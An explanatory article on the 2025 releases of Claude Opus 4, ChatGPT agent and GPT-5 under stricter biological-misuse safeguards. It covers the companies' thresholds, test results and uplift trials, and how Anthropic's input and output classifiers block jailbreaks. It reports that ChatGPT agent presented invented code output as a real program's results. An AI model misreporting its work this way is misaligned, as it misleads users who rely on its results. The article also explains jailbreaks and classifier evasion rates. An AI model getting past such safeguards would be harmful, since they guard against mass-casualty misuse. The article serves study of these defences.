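# The first AI releases under elevated biological-misuse safeguards: Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 in 2025

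## What were the three releases, and what did "elevated safeguards" mean?

Between May and August 2025, two American artificial-intelligence companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, released three products with new protections against their use in making biological weapons. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 first, and OpenAI followed with ChatGPT agent and then GPT-5. All three run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text that can answer questions, write, and carry out tasks when asked in ordinary language. Both companies had already written rules for the point at which such a model might have enough biological knowledge to help an amateur build a weapon. In all three cases, the company chose to act as though its model had reached that point, without claiming to know that it had.

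The concern centres on biology because security there depends heavily on who has the knowledge, and because the possible harm is so large. *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development* (Nolan, 2025) quoted Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, on the first point. He said that materials are less of a barrier to biological threats than to nuclear weapons, so security depends more on how few people have the knowledge and laboratory skills. A language model could give more people that knowledge. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo interviewed Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, for TIME. Kaplan reckoned that most other terrorist methods might kill ten or a hundred people, and compared that with the millions who died of COVID.

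### The sequence, May to August 2025

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. According to its announcement, the company had released all its previous models under AI Safety Level 2, a baseline that included training models to refuse dangerous weapons requests and defending against opportunistic theft. Opus 4 was the first released under the stricter AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Anthropic's previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had shown some improvement on tests related to biological weapons. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet established that they were needed. The less capable Claude Sonnet 4 did not come near the level of concern.

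ChatGPT agent followed on 17 July, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk*. OpenAI described it as a combination of earlier tools, able to research a question across many web pages, operate websites through a remote browser, and run code. It was the first product for which OpenAI activated the protections that its own rules attach to a "High" level of biological and chemical capability.

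In the *ChatGPT agent* system card, the document a developer publishes alongside a model to report its tests and protections, OpenAI wrote that it had decided to "treat" the launch as High as a precaution. It did not have definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Some press accounts made the classification sound firmer than it was. Nolan, for example, wrote that it meant the model could give novices meaningful assistance.

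GPT-5 came out on 7 August. It combines a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that picks between them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company applied the High treatment to the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. Its reason had shifted slightly since July. OpenAI judged that the model was still "on the cusp" of the threshold and mainly wanted to prepare the organisation for later updates that might be more capable. The fast models stayed outside the High category until 2026, when *GPT-5.5 Instant* became the first of OpenAI's "Instant" models to receive the same treatment.

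### Two company policies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework governed these decisions. Under each, the company describes a dangerous ability before any of its models has it, tests new models for it, and commits to stronger protections once a model has that ability.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May, eight days before Opus 4 launched. The relevant threshold is CBRN-3, where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. A model crosses this threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons". Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

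OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version of 15 April 2025) sets the High threshold for biology and chemistry at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same person could do without the model, and OpenAI set that baseline as unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Here too, a novice is someone with a basic relevant technical background, rather than someone with no training at all.

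| | Anthropic: CBRN-3 | OpenAI: High, biological and chemical |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons in scope | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Known biological and chemical threats; testing concentrates on biology |
| Duties on crossing | ASL-3 Deployment Standard and ASL-3 Security Standard, plus a check that the next level up is unnecessary | Misuse safeguards at "High" standard before outside release; security controls at "High" standard |
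| If tests leave doubt | Act as though the model has crossed | An internal group weighs all the evidence and may ask for deeper research |
| Next threshold | Substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes | Help to an expert in developing a highly dangerous new threat, or automation of the whole production cycle |

The two thresholds are similar, though a model could in principle cross one and not the other. They depend heavily on the words "significantly" and "meaningful", which neither definition quantifies. Anthropic also worded CBRN-3 differently in its launch report, where the threshold concerns help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" a weapon. On a literal reading, the "or" makes the threshold easier to cross, since help with a single stage would be enough.

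In both cases, crossing the threshold requires more than training a model to refuse. Under the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, Anthropic must show that its system is "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". To do so, it has to map the likely threats, build several layers of defence, test them by trying to defeat them (red-teaming), fix breaches quickly and keep monitoring after release. The Security Standard requires Anthropic to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, against criminal groups, terrorist organisations and corporate spies, but not against state hackers who target the company specifically.

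OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a High model. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it.

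Anthropic placed Opus 4 under ASL-3 without finding that it was dangerous. Under the company's rule for doubtful cases, if it cannot show that a model is safely below the threshold, it must treat the model as if it were above. Kaplan told Perrigo that the company was not claiming that the model was risky, only that it was close enough that Anthropic could not rule the risk out. Anthropic also kept the option of returning Opus 4 to the lower level if further testing cleared it.

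Both policies were voluntary. Perrigo noted that Anthropic itself judged whether it was complying with the RSP, that a breach carried no outside penalty beyond damage to its reputation, and that Congress had passed no regulation of frontier AI to take the policy's place. The companies could also change the terms. Anthropic lists nine versions of the RSP between September 2023 and July 2026, including a complete rewrite in February 2026. OpenAI's framework lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, judges that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival.

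### Why this was a new kind of release

Earlier models also had safeguards: they refused dangerous requests, and the companies monitored for abuse. But the case for releasing them did not depend on these safeguards working. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that until then "our models' own limitations have given us confidence" that releases were safe, because even with safeguards off, its most advanced models were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology. Someone who got past the refusals might get an embarrassing result but, by OpenAI's assessment, would not be much closer to a mass-casualty weapon.

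The companies could no longer fully rely on that argument for Opus 4, ChatGPT agent or gpt-5-thinking. They now had to argue that even if the model could help a novice build a weapon, people could not get a useful amount of that help from it. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch written the week after the July launch, said that OpenAI's safeguards were "load-bearing" for the first time. Barak said publicly that it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT agent without comprehensive protections.

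It is harder to keep showing that a model is safe because of its safeguards than that it is safe because it is too weak to be dangerous. A test of what a model knows can be finished before release, but a safeguard has to keep working against people looking for a way around it for as long as the product is on sale. The companies also had a fallback argument, since they had not established that the models were dangerous. If the models were not, a failed safeguard would matter much less.

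The models themselves may not have changed as sharply as the companies' reasoning did. The AI Lab Watch post argued that OpenAI had not really ruled out dangerous biological capability in o3, which it released in April 2025 without treating it as High capability. o3 had outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions matched to their specialties, and the post complained that OpenAI had never explained why this did not amount to meaningful help. If that criticism is right, OpenAI had already made the new kind of release some months before it acknowledged doing so.

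### Six terms, and a bakery

A few technical terms recur in what the companies and their critics wrote about these releases, and one harmless example can illustrate them all. Suppose a bakery puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about bread and trains it to keep the bakery's recipes secret.

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a customer might find a wording that makes a bakery's chatbot reveal its sourdough recipe, though the same wording may not work for any other recipe. A *universal jailbreak* is one prompting strategy that works on most of the forbidden questions in a domain, so it would get the customer most of the bakery's recipes. In its report on the Opus 4 safeguards, Anthropic was most concerned about "highly effective" universal jailbreaks, which draw out detailed and accurate answers. Some jailbreaks also make the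 model less capable, so the customer might get recipes with the wrong quantities.

The bakery might respond by adding a *classifier guard*, a separate model that checks the customers' questions and the chatbot's answers and blocks any that contain a secret recipe. The guard works even when a customer has found a way to get the chatbot to reveal one. It will also sometimes block a harmless exchange, such as a question about how yeast works, which is called a false positive.

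To find out how much it needs to protect, the bakery would want to test a *helpful-only model*, a version of the chatbot that hasn't been trained to refuse, so testers can see which recipes it can provide. OpenAI had outside biologists test a model of this kind before it released ChatGPT agent.

*Uplift* is how much a model improves what people can do, compared with the other tools they have. If beginners bake no better with a chatbot than with a cookbook and a search engine, the chatbot provides no uplift, however fluent its answers are. Both companies' thresholds are based on the same comparison, applied to biological misuse.

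Finally, the chatbot is a *hosted model*. Customers type into a web page, and computers controlled by the bakery's supplier send back the answers. The supplier doesn't share the weights, so nobody else can switch off the guard. Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 all reached the public this way.

### The assumption of long use

The companies worried more about universal jailbreaks than single leaks because they believed a novice would need a model's help repeatedly. They saw making a biological weapon as a long process with many ways to fail, in which one answer would not get anybody far.

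Anthropic reached this conclusion after consulting biosecurity specialists, including the organisation SecureBio. The specialists said the work requires considerable knowledge and skill, is prone to failure, and often stalls at one or more bottleneck steps. A model would therefore mostly help with long processes that need repeated exchanges. OpenAI worked with outside experts to trace how someone might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus, and estimated that an actor would need to keep probing and using the model over "weeks or months".

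Anthropic stated that its ASL-3 safeguards do not aim to stop someone from extracting a commonly available single fact, such as the chemical formula of a known nerve agent, or to defend against jailbreaks that are not universal. A novice who had to invent a new jailbreak for every question would make slow progress and leave a record of failed attempts, whereas with a universal jailbreak the same novice could ask all the questions a project required.

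The second choice is to rely partly on detecting misuse while it is happening. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biosecurity, concluded from OpenAI's estimate that detection and intervention become feasible if an attacker has to come back for weeks. Even after a safeguard fails, there may still be time to close the account or repair the flaw before any weapon exists.

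The assumption is reasonable, but outsiders can check little of it. Anthropic withheld the details of its threat scenarios to avoid encouraging misuse, and said it was still unsure how long a person would need access. OpenAI acknowledged that its analysis was sensitive to its assumptions about attackers' motives, resources and effort. It also prepared for a second kind of user, the trained expert who wants help with a known biological threat. Such a person presumably has fewer gaps to fill and might need fewer answers, so the need for long use would offer less protection. The AI Lab Watch post doubted that persistence would be much of an obstacle even for ordinary users. It considered the premise that users could not jailbreak the system persistently to be the weakest part of OpenAI's case, and expected banned users to open other accounts.

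This reasoning also depends on the model staying on the company's servers. Anthropic warned that stolen weights would give an attacker "persistent and unfettered access" on outside machines, with no monitoring or safeguards. That would allow the long, repeated use that the threat scenarios describe. Anthropic also wrote that it might be difficult or impossible for a model with published weights to pass the red-teaming that ASL-3 requires, because people could probably remove the safeguards by further training.

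## Were the models dangerous enough to need the safeguards?

None of the tests that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2025 proved that a novice could build a biological weapon with one of these three models. But the models scored too high for either company to confidently rule it out. The two companies gave different reasons for adding safeguards when the evidence was inconclusive.

### Why the companies acted without proof

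In the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic divided its tests into two kinds. A rule-out test has a score that any dangerous model should reach, so a model that falls short is probably safe. A rule-in test has a much higher score, which a model should reach only if it has the dangerous ability. Rule-in tests usually need human volunteers and are harder to run, so most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests. If a model reaches the score on a rule-out test, Anthropic can no longer use that test to rule out danger, but the result doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

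Opus 4 clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it "performed qualitatively differently from any model they previously tested". The company noted that models take longer to assess as they get closer to the threshold for requiring stronger protections. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* also gave a practical reason for acting early. The company expected its first version of the protections to need a lot of refinement, and acting early let it start that work before they were needed.

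OpenAI justified the safeguards for ChatGPT agent in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) by arguing that its previous models were already close to High capability, and that several minor improvements could together take a model over the threshold. This addresses a weakness in comparing each model only with the one before it, since a developer could approve every release as a small step and still end up well past the threshold. However, it doesn't help anyone tell which step mattered.

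OpenAI's main reason for GPT-5, preparing the organisation for later updates, would hold even if GPT-5 itself were harmless.

### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The participants were hired through the outside firms SepalAI and Mercor. One group had only basic internet resources. Others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed and with extended reasoning and research tools. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

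The group with only the internet averaged 25 per cent, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42 per cent, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent. Anthropic calculated the uplift by dividing each assisted group's score by the internet group's, which gave 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an uplift of 1.53 when Deloitte applied the same rubric to it. Every participant made at least one critical mistake.

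Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53, which Anthropic judged "sufficiently close" to 2.8 that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. This seems reasonable, because each group had so few people, and both scores had a margin of 13 points either way, that the true ratio could easily have been above 2.8.

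The upper cut-off may have been impossible to reach. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed eight developers' biological testing for Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI. They pointed out that five times a baseline of 25 per cent is 125 per cent, which nobody can score if the rubric stops at 100. Anthropic's alternative cut-off, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, has the same problem if it means the gap between the two groups' scores. Anthropic published neither the rubric nor the range of possible scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether any model could have failed the trial outright.

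Anthropic's other tests gave a mixed picture:

| Test | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-planning trial, uplift over internet alone | 2.53 | 1.70 | Acceptable up to 2.8; significant added risk from 5 |
| First long virology task, best of five attempts | 0.83 | 0.55 | Ruled out below 0.50; ruled in above 0.80 |
| Second long virology task, five attempts | 0.72 | 0.635 | Ruled out below 0.50; ruled in above 0.80 |
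| Weapons knowledge questions on which the model beat experts | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |

The virology tasks are the strongest evidence that Opus 4 needed the safeguards. They require a model to carry out a long process on its own, designing a workflow and writing laboratory protocols, and to get every part right. Opus 4 passed the rule-in threshold on one task and came fairly close on the other. But on the knowledge questions it did slightly worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had beaten the experts on 18 of them, although Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. No model completed another SecureBio test that involved getting past the checks gene-synthesis companies run on orders.

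Deloitte's biosecurity staff also spent three days questioning the models, with and without their refusal training. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of acquiring a weapon. They saw some improvement in Sonnet 4 too, but not enough to increase harm. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 because of this gap. The decision looks sensible, but the evidence separated the two models less clearly than their labels suggest. Sonnet 4 scored above the rule-out threshold on both virology tasks, in a middle zone where Anthropic's procedure called for more evaluation. In the planning trial, the company used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the one it released. Anthropic planned further testing but did not expect the results to change its decision.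 The main reasons for treating the models differently were that Opus 4 did better on nearly everything and that the outside experts also judged it better.

Few other developers had comparable evidence. In *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, listed a human uplift trial for only one of seven companies, Anthropic. It listed none for OpenAI or Meta, although Ho and Berg mention an earlier trial that used Meta's Llama 3.

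### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI relied more on question sets and expert opinion. Eight people from SecureBio tried a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent and found it roughly as good as o3 overall, but better on tasks that benefited from searching and combining many sources. They thought this gave it some new abilities that would be useful to a malicious user.

The clearest number came from World-Class Biology, a set of questions that SecureBio built around expertise few scientists have. The testers chose ten questions that depended on finding obscure publications and o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

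This result is real but small. SecureBio picked the questions partly because o3 failed them, which made o3 look weaker than it is. Three weeks later, in the GPT-5 tests, o3 scored 44 per cent on the same benchmark. Luck could also explain some of the gap. If the agent had a 15 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, the same as o3's average, it would get four or more right about one time in twenty.

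Other parts of SecureBio's assessment showed less improvement. ChatGPT agent did no better than o3 on 15 hard virology questions. On two other question sets, covering dangerous pathogens and molecular biology, it scored below o3, but during testing it had apparently started answering after a few seconds instead of researching. When it couldn't run a specialised biological design program, it wrote substitute code and presented the output as the real program's, so a user without the training to notice would have been working from invented results.

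OpenAI also asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. They gave it an average of about 7.7 out of 10 for success on the tasks they tried. They rated it about as good as a subject specialist on tasks that only required answering questions, but it was weaker when it had to use tools and carry out steps itself.

The experts who reviewed ChatGPT agent thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who already had laboratory experience and judgement. An undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skills. The model also gave wrong details that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars. Since the High threshold concerns novices, the review suggests on this point that ChatGPT agent was below it. But the experts warned that the real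 threat was a persistent, resourceful novice.

### GPT-5

The case that gpt-5-thinking was more dangerous than earlier models was even weaker. SecureBio ran its question sets ten times on each model, and OpenAI published the averages. The human experts answered questions chosen to match their specialities.

| SecureBio question set | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
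| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 46.0% | 44.8% | no figure |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | no figure |

The new model, gpt-5-thinking, scored slightly below o3 on some test sets and slightly above it on others. The helpful-only versions of the two models also scored similarly on longer tasks, with 0.825 and 0.830 on one that involved virology design. With its safeguards on, gpt-5-thinking refused every prompt in SecureBio's longer evaluations.

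Both models did far better than the experts in the table, but the comparison depends on the test. OpenAI gave 19 scientists with doctorates a set of questions about faulty laboratory protocols, and the median scientist scored 42 per cent. Every model OpenAI tested, including ChatGPT agent, scored lower. For a newer set, built from unpublished protocols that scientists had used themselves, OpenAI set its indicative threshold at 36.4 per cent, the score of a strong human expert. The highest-scoring model on that set was gpt-5-thinking, one percentage point ahead of o3.

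These results give little reason to think GPT-5 needed the extra safeguards if o3 did not. But if the doubts in the AI Lab Watch post about OpenAI's decision on o3 were right, both models may have needed them.

### From test scores to real harm

All of this evidence concerns answers and written plans. Making a weapon also takes hands-on work, and neither company could measure how much a good answer helps with that. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4 system card that it did not know how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world. It was using a probabilistic model to estimate this and had funded longer studies of hands-on skill.

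Ho and Berg considered low scores much more informative than high ones. A model that cannot answer basic virology questions is unlikely to help anyone much, but correct answers to hard questions don't show whether a model would be useful to a beginner in the lab. They thought SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test was the most informative of the published tests because it covers practical problems that people normally learn to solve through experience, but they were still reluctant to infer uplift from multiple-choice questions.

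Ho and Berg also set out two objections from people who doubt that language models add much to biological risk. One is that laboratory work depends on physical skill, which people learn by practice and text conveys badly. The other is that an attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to assemble without attracting attention. Ho and Berg accepted that existing tests barely addressed either objection. They were less sure how strong the objections were, since many people already have access to laboratories and virologists do not generally name physical skill as the main obstacle.

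A large experiment has since tested the first objection. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that used harmless materials and together modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use leading language models. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to use.

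The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The models showed some signs of helping. On growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, although it met it among people who attended nearly every session. The model group also finished about six days earlier. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the model group reached the step. When Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that language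 models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that the models made success less likely.

Participants in the model group rated the models as less helpful at the end than in week two, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task, and beginners may not have known enough to spot the errors. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

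How far this applies to the three releases depends on which models the participants used. Opus 4, o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 models were available throughout, but GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. ChatGPT agent is not on the trial's list of models. Claude models accounted for about a quarter of total use, so the trial tested the best assistants of mid-2025 as a group rather than Opus 4 alone.

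The researchers had the safety classifiers turned off, so the classifiers did not cause the weak results. Turning them off does not by itself make a model helpful-only, so the models could still have refused some requests, though they should have had less reason to because the tasks were harmless.

The trial was also too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success, because so few people in either group completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group to complete them. They calculated that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting such an effect at the actual completion rates, and warned against using their results to estimate the worst case. Participants were also given a laboratory and materials and worked on separate tasks, whereas an attacker would have to set up a laboratory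 and carry out the whole process. But real attackers might be more determined and have more time than the trial's eight weeks.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of major AI developers, helped fund the study, along with Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI helped with its design and operations. The funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main measure in advance and analysed the results without knowing who had used a model. This makes it less likely that the companies' involvement shaped the outcome.

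### Needless caution or justified precaution?

These results support a good case that the safeguards were unnecessary. Opus 4 stayed under Anthropic's lower cut-off in the planning trial, and people using it still made mistakes that would have ruined their plans. OpenAI's own experts doubted that an inexperienced person could succeed with ChatGPT agent, and GPT-5 was hardly different from a model already on sale. When researchers later tested novices in a laboratory, language models made no detectable difference to how many finished the core work. For a typical task, the models plausibly multiplied the success rate by 2.62 at most, which is below the 2.8 that Anthropic had considered acceptable. However, Anthropic's ratio compares scores on written plans rather than success rates in a laboratory.

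Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten the human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, so no score on that test could have cleared Opus 4. If developers must add safeguards whenever they can't rule out danger, and the tests for ruling it out keep becoming too easy, they will eventually have to add safeguards to every new model, whether or not it is dangerous.

The case for precaution starts with what the companies knew when they had to decide. The laboratory trial ended on 22 August 2025, two weeks after GPT-5 launched, and its results came out the following February. Before the trial began, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27 per cent of participants with language models would complete the core tasks, compared with 12 per cent of those without. Their forecast was wrong, but a company that expected a substantial effect in May 2025 shared the view of informed people.

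Three weeks after the Opus 4 launch, Ho and Berg wrote that they did not think the tests were strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They still considered Anthropic "largely justified", because the tests left the danger plausible and nobody had better ones. This seems right for Opus 4, since the possible harm was very large, outside experts had noticed a change, and the model had passed a rule-in mark on one demanding task. Anthropic could also remove the safeguards later if they proved unnecessary, but adding them after someone had built a weapon would be too late.

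The same argument is weaker for ChatGPT agent, which showed narrow gains in testing, and weakest for GPT-5, which showed almost none. OpenAI's decision on those two is easier to defend as preparation than as a response to its test results. The laboratory trial makes it less likely that any of the three models would have helped a typical novice a great deal. It does not rule out a moderate effect, or a large one for an unusually capable and persistent person, the case that most worried OpenAI's reviewers.

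OpenAI has since treated more of its models as High, including GPT-5.5 Instant in 2026. Anthropic rewrote its policy that year, so the labels on its later models may not mean exactly what ASL-3 meant for Opus 4.

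## How did Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4 work?

Anthropic protected Claude Opus 4 with several layers of safeguards and did not expect any of them to be perfect. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added separate classifiers to block requests and answers that got past this training, and looked for successful jailbreaks to fix the classifiers. Anthropic justified the release by arguing that strong jailbreaks would be hard to find and would soon stop working, so a novice could not rely on them for a project that took weeks or months.

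### From question to answer

Suppose someone asks Opus 4 how to carry out one step in making a dangerous virus. An input classifier checks the request and can block it. If the request gets through, Opus 4 may still refuse, because Anthropic trained it to. If Opus 4 starts to answer, an output classifier checks the answer as it appears and can cut it off.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the method behind these guards four months before the launch. Both classifiers are language models that Anthropic trained for this one task. The input classifier judges the whole prompt. After every token, which is a word or part of a word, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the answer stops. Because these checks run during the answer, users can read it as the model writes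 it.

The output classifier therefore has to learn to judge unfinished answers. In training, it receives full answers labelled harmful or harmless, and its prediction at every token counts towards its error. At first, each prediction depends only on the score at the current token. By the end, it depends on the highest score so far, because a system that has already stopped an answer can't take the decision back. Sharma and colleagues moved gradually from one to the other:

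prediction = (1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. Using the highest score from the start could make training unstable, because the classifier would learn from only one token in each answer.

Each classifier can catch attacks that the other misses. The output classifier can catch a harmful answer however the user worded the request, and the input classifier can catch prompts meant to disguise the answer. To measure what each layer added, Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the prompts from an earlier red-teaming programme against different combinations of safeguards. About 16 per cent succeeded against a helpful-only model and 14 per cent against a model with refusal training. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2 per cent, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5 per cent.

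The helpful-only figure is probably so low because many testers had reworded their questions until even a model without safeguards no longer gave a harmful answer. The classifiers accounted for nearly all of the reduction in harmful answers in this comparison. However, the prompts came from people already trying to get around refusals, so refusal training probably works better against someone who simply asks.

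### How the classifiers learned what to block

Anthropic started with a written list of rules, which it calls a constitution. For Opus 4, it classified uses of the model as prohibited, clearly permitted, or borderline. Borderline uses could be legitimate but were also relevant to making a weapon, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may need some of the same knowledge.

Language models then wrote most of the training examples. In the method Sharma and colleagues described, a helpful-only model writes questions for each category, then harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes accidental refusals. The researchers create more examples by translating and rewording the existing ones and applying known jailbreaks to them, and they use a model to generate new attacks. They also add ordinary harmless material from contractors. If a new threat appears, they can change the written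 rules and generate new examples, which is much faster than collecting them by hand.

The harmless examples are meant to stop the classifiers from blocking too much. The first prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then built a version covering chemical weapons, with more harmless categories, new thresholds and smaller classifiers. It refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the model without classifiers, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

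For the system that guarded Opus 4, which was neither of these, Anthropic said only that it expected false positives to affect a narrow range of traffic and that the system required a moderate amount of extra computing. The company also used smaller classifiers in production than in its earlier red-teaming and aimed for fewer false positives. Both choices could weaken the safeguards. In experiments by Sharma and colleagues, larger classifiers caught more attacks at the same false-positive rate.

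Anthropic has kept adjusting this trade-off on later models. It set a wider "safety margin" for Claude Fable 5, for instance, which blocks more harmless requests in return for greater confidence of catching harmful ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a later generation of the classifiers, developed with efficiency as a main aim.

### Biology only, with exemptions

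At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the CBRN-3 threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. If someone asked Opus 4 for help with a chemical weapon, its refusal training applied but the new classifiers did not. Anthropic said it was considering extending them to some of the other weapons.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic explained that it prioritized biological threats that could cause a pandemic. It said a chemical attack on that scale would probably take many smaller attacks, with more chances to detect them. Keeping the safeguards narrow also leaves most users unaffected, which Anthropic thought would reduce the number of people with a reason to look for jailbreaks.

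But the narrow scope makes some of the earlier evidence less relevant. The classifiers in Anthropic's public red-teaming challenge guarded against chemical weapons questions, and Sharma and colleagues found that some questions were much easier to jailbreak than others. Classifiers that work well on chemistry questions may not work as well on biology questions.

Anthropic also let some organisations use Opus 4 without the classifiers if the classifiers would block their legitimate work. It checked that each organisation was genuine, had basic security measures and had followed Anthropic's usage policy. It continued to monitor their use and could turn the classifiers back on.

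Anthropic reported that, by February 2026, one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 of these exemptions and a few hundred other users also had them. US government users with secret or top secret clearance could use Anthropic's models without the classifiers on isolated networks. Since November 2025, large organisations have received exemptions only for the individual employees who need them.

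### Tests before release

According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company ran the classifiers it planned to release on several sets of questions and attacks. It counted an item as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the prompt or the model's answer.

| Test | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP, questions on knowledge related to dangerous weapons | 64.6% |
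| Virology Capabilities Test | 72.3% |
| Prompts from an internal trial about planning a biological attack | 100% |
| 25 harmful biology questions, altered with known jailbreaks | 99.7% |
| Successful attacks from an earlier bug bounty | 98.3% (earlier system: 93.1%) |

The two lowest figures look worse than they are, because Anthropic did not expect to block every question in either test. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) uses questions that are related to dangerous knowledge but not directly useful for an attack, and the Virology Capabilities Test also leaves out some clearly hazardous information. A perfect score might even be a bad sign, because the classifiers would be blocking some legitimate science. But outsiders don't know which questions got through, so they cannot tell whether the classifiers let through the right ones.

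The 100 per cent result is more relevant because the prompts came from trial participants planning an attack of the kind that worried Anthropic. The classifiers recognised the subject, but the participants presumably had no reason to hide what they were asking, so the result does not show how well the classifiers would work against a determined attacker.

The 99.7 per cent result comes from about 10,000 examples, which Anthropic produced by applying many known jailbreaks to the 25 questions. Roughly 30 got through. But defenders can prepare for jailbreaks they already know. When Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical weapons classifiers on 5,681 attacks that used methods absent from the training examples, the guarded model refused just over 95 per cent. Although the two systems are different, this suggests that new attacks would get through more often than known ones.

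The last result in the table comes from testing on real attacks that had drawn at least half as much detail from a model as a helpful-only version would give. The new classifiers missed 1.7 per cent of these attacks, compared with 6.9 per cent for the system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. This is a clear improvement, but the attackers had worked against an early version of the classifiers and might have found different weaknesses with time to study the new ones.

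### Finding and repairing jailbreaks

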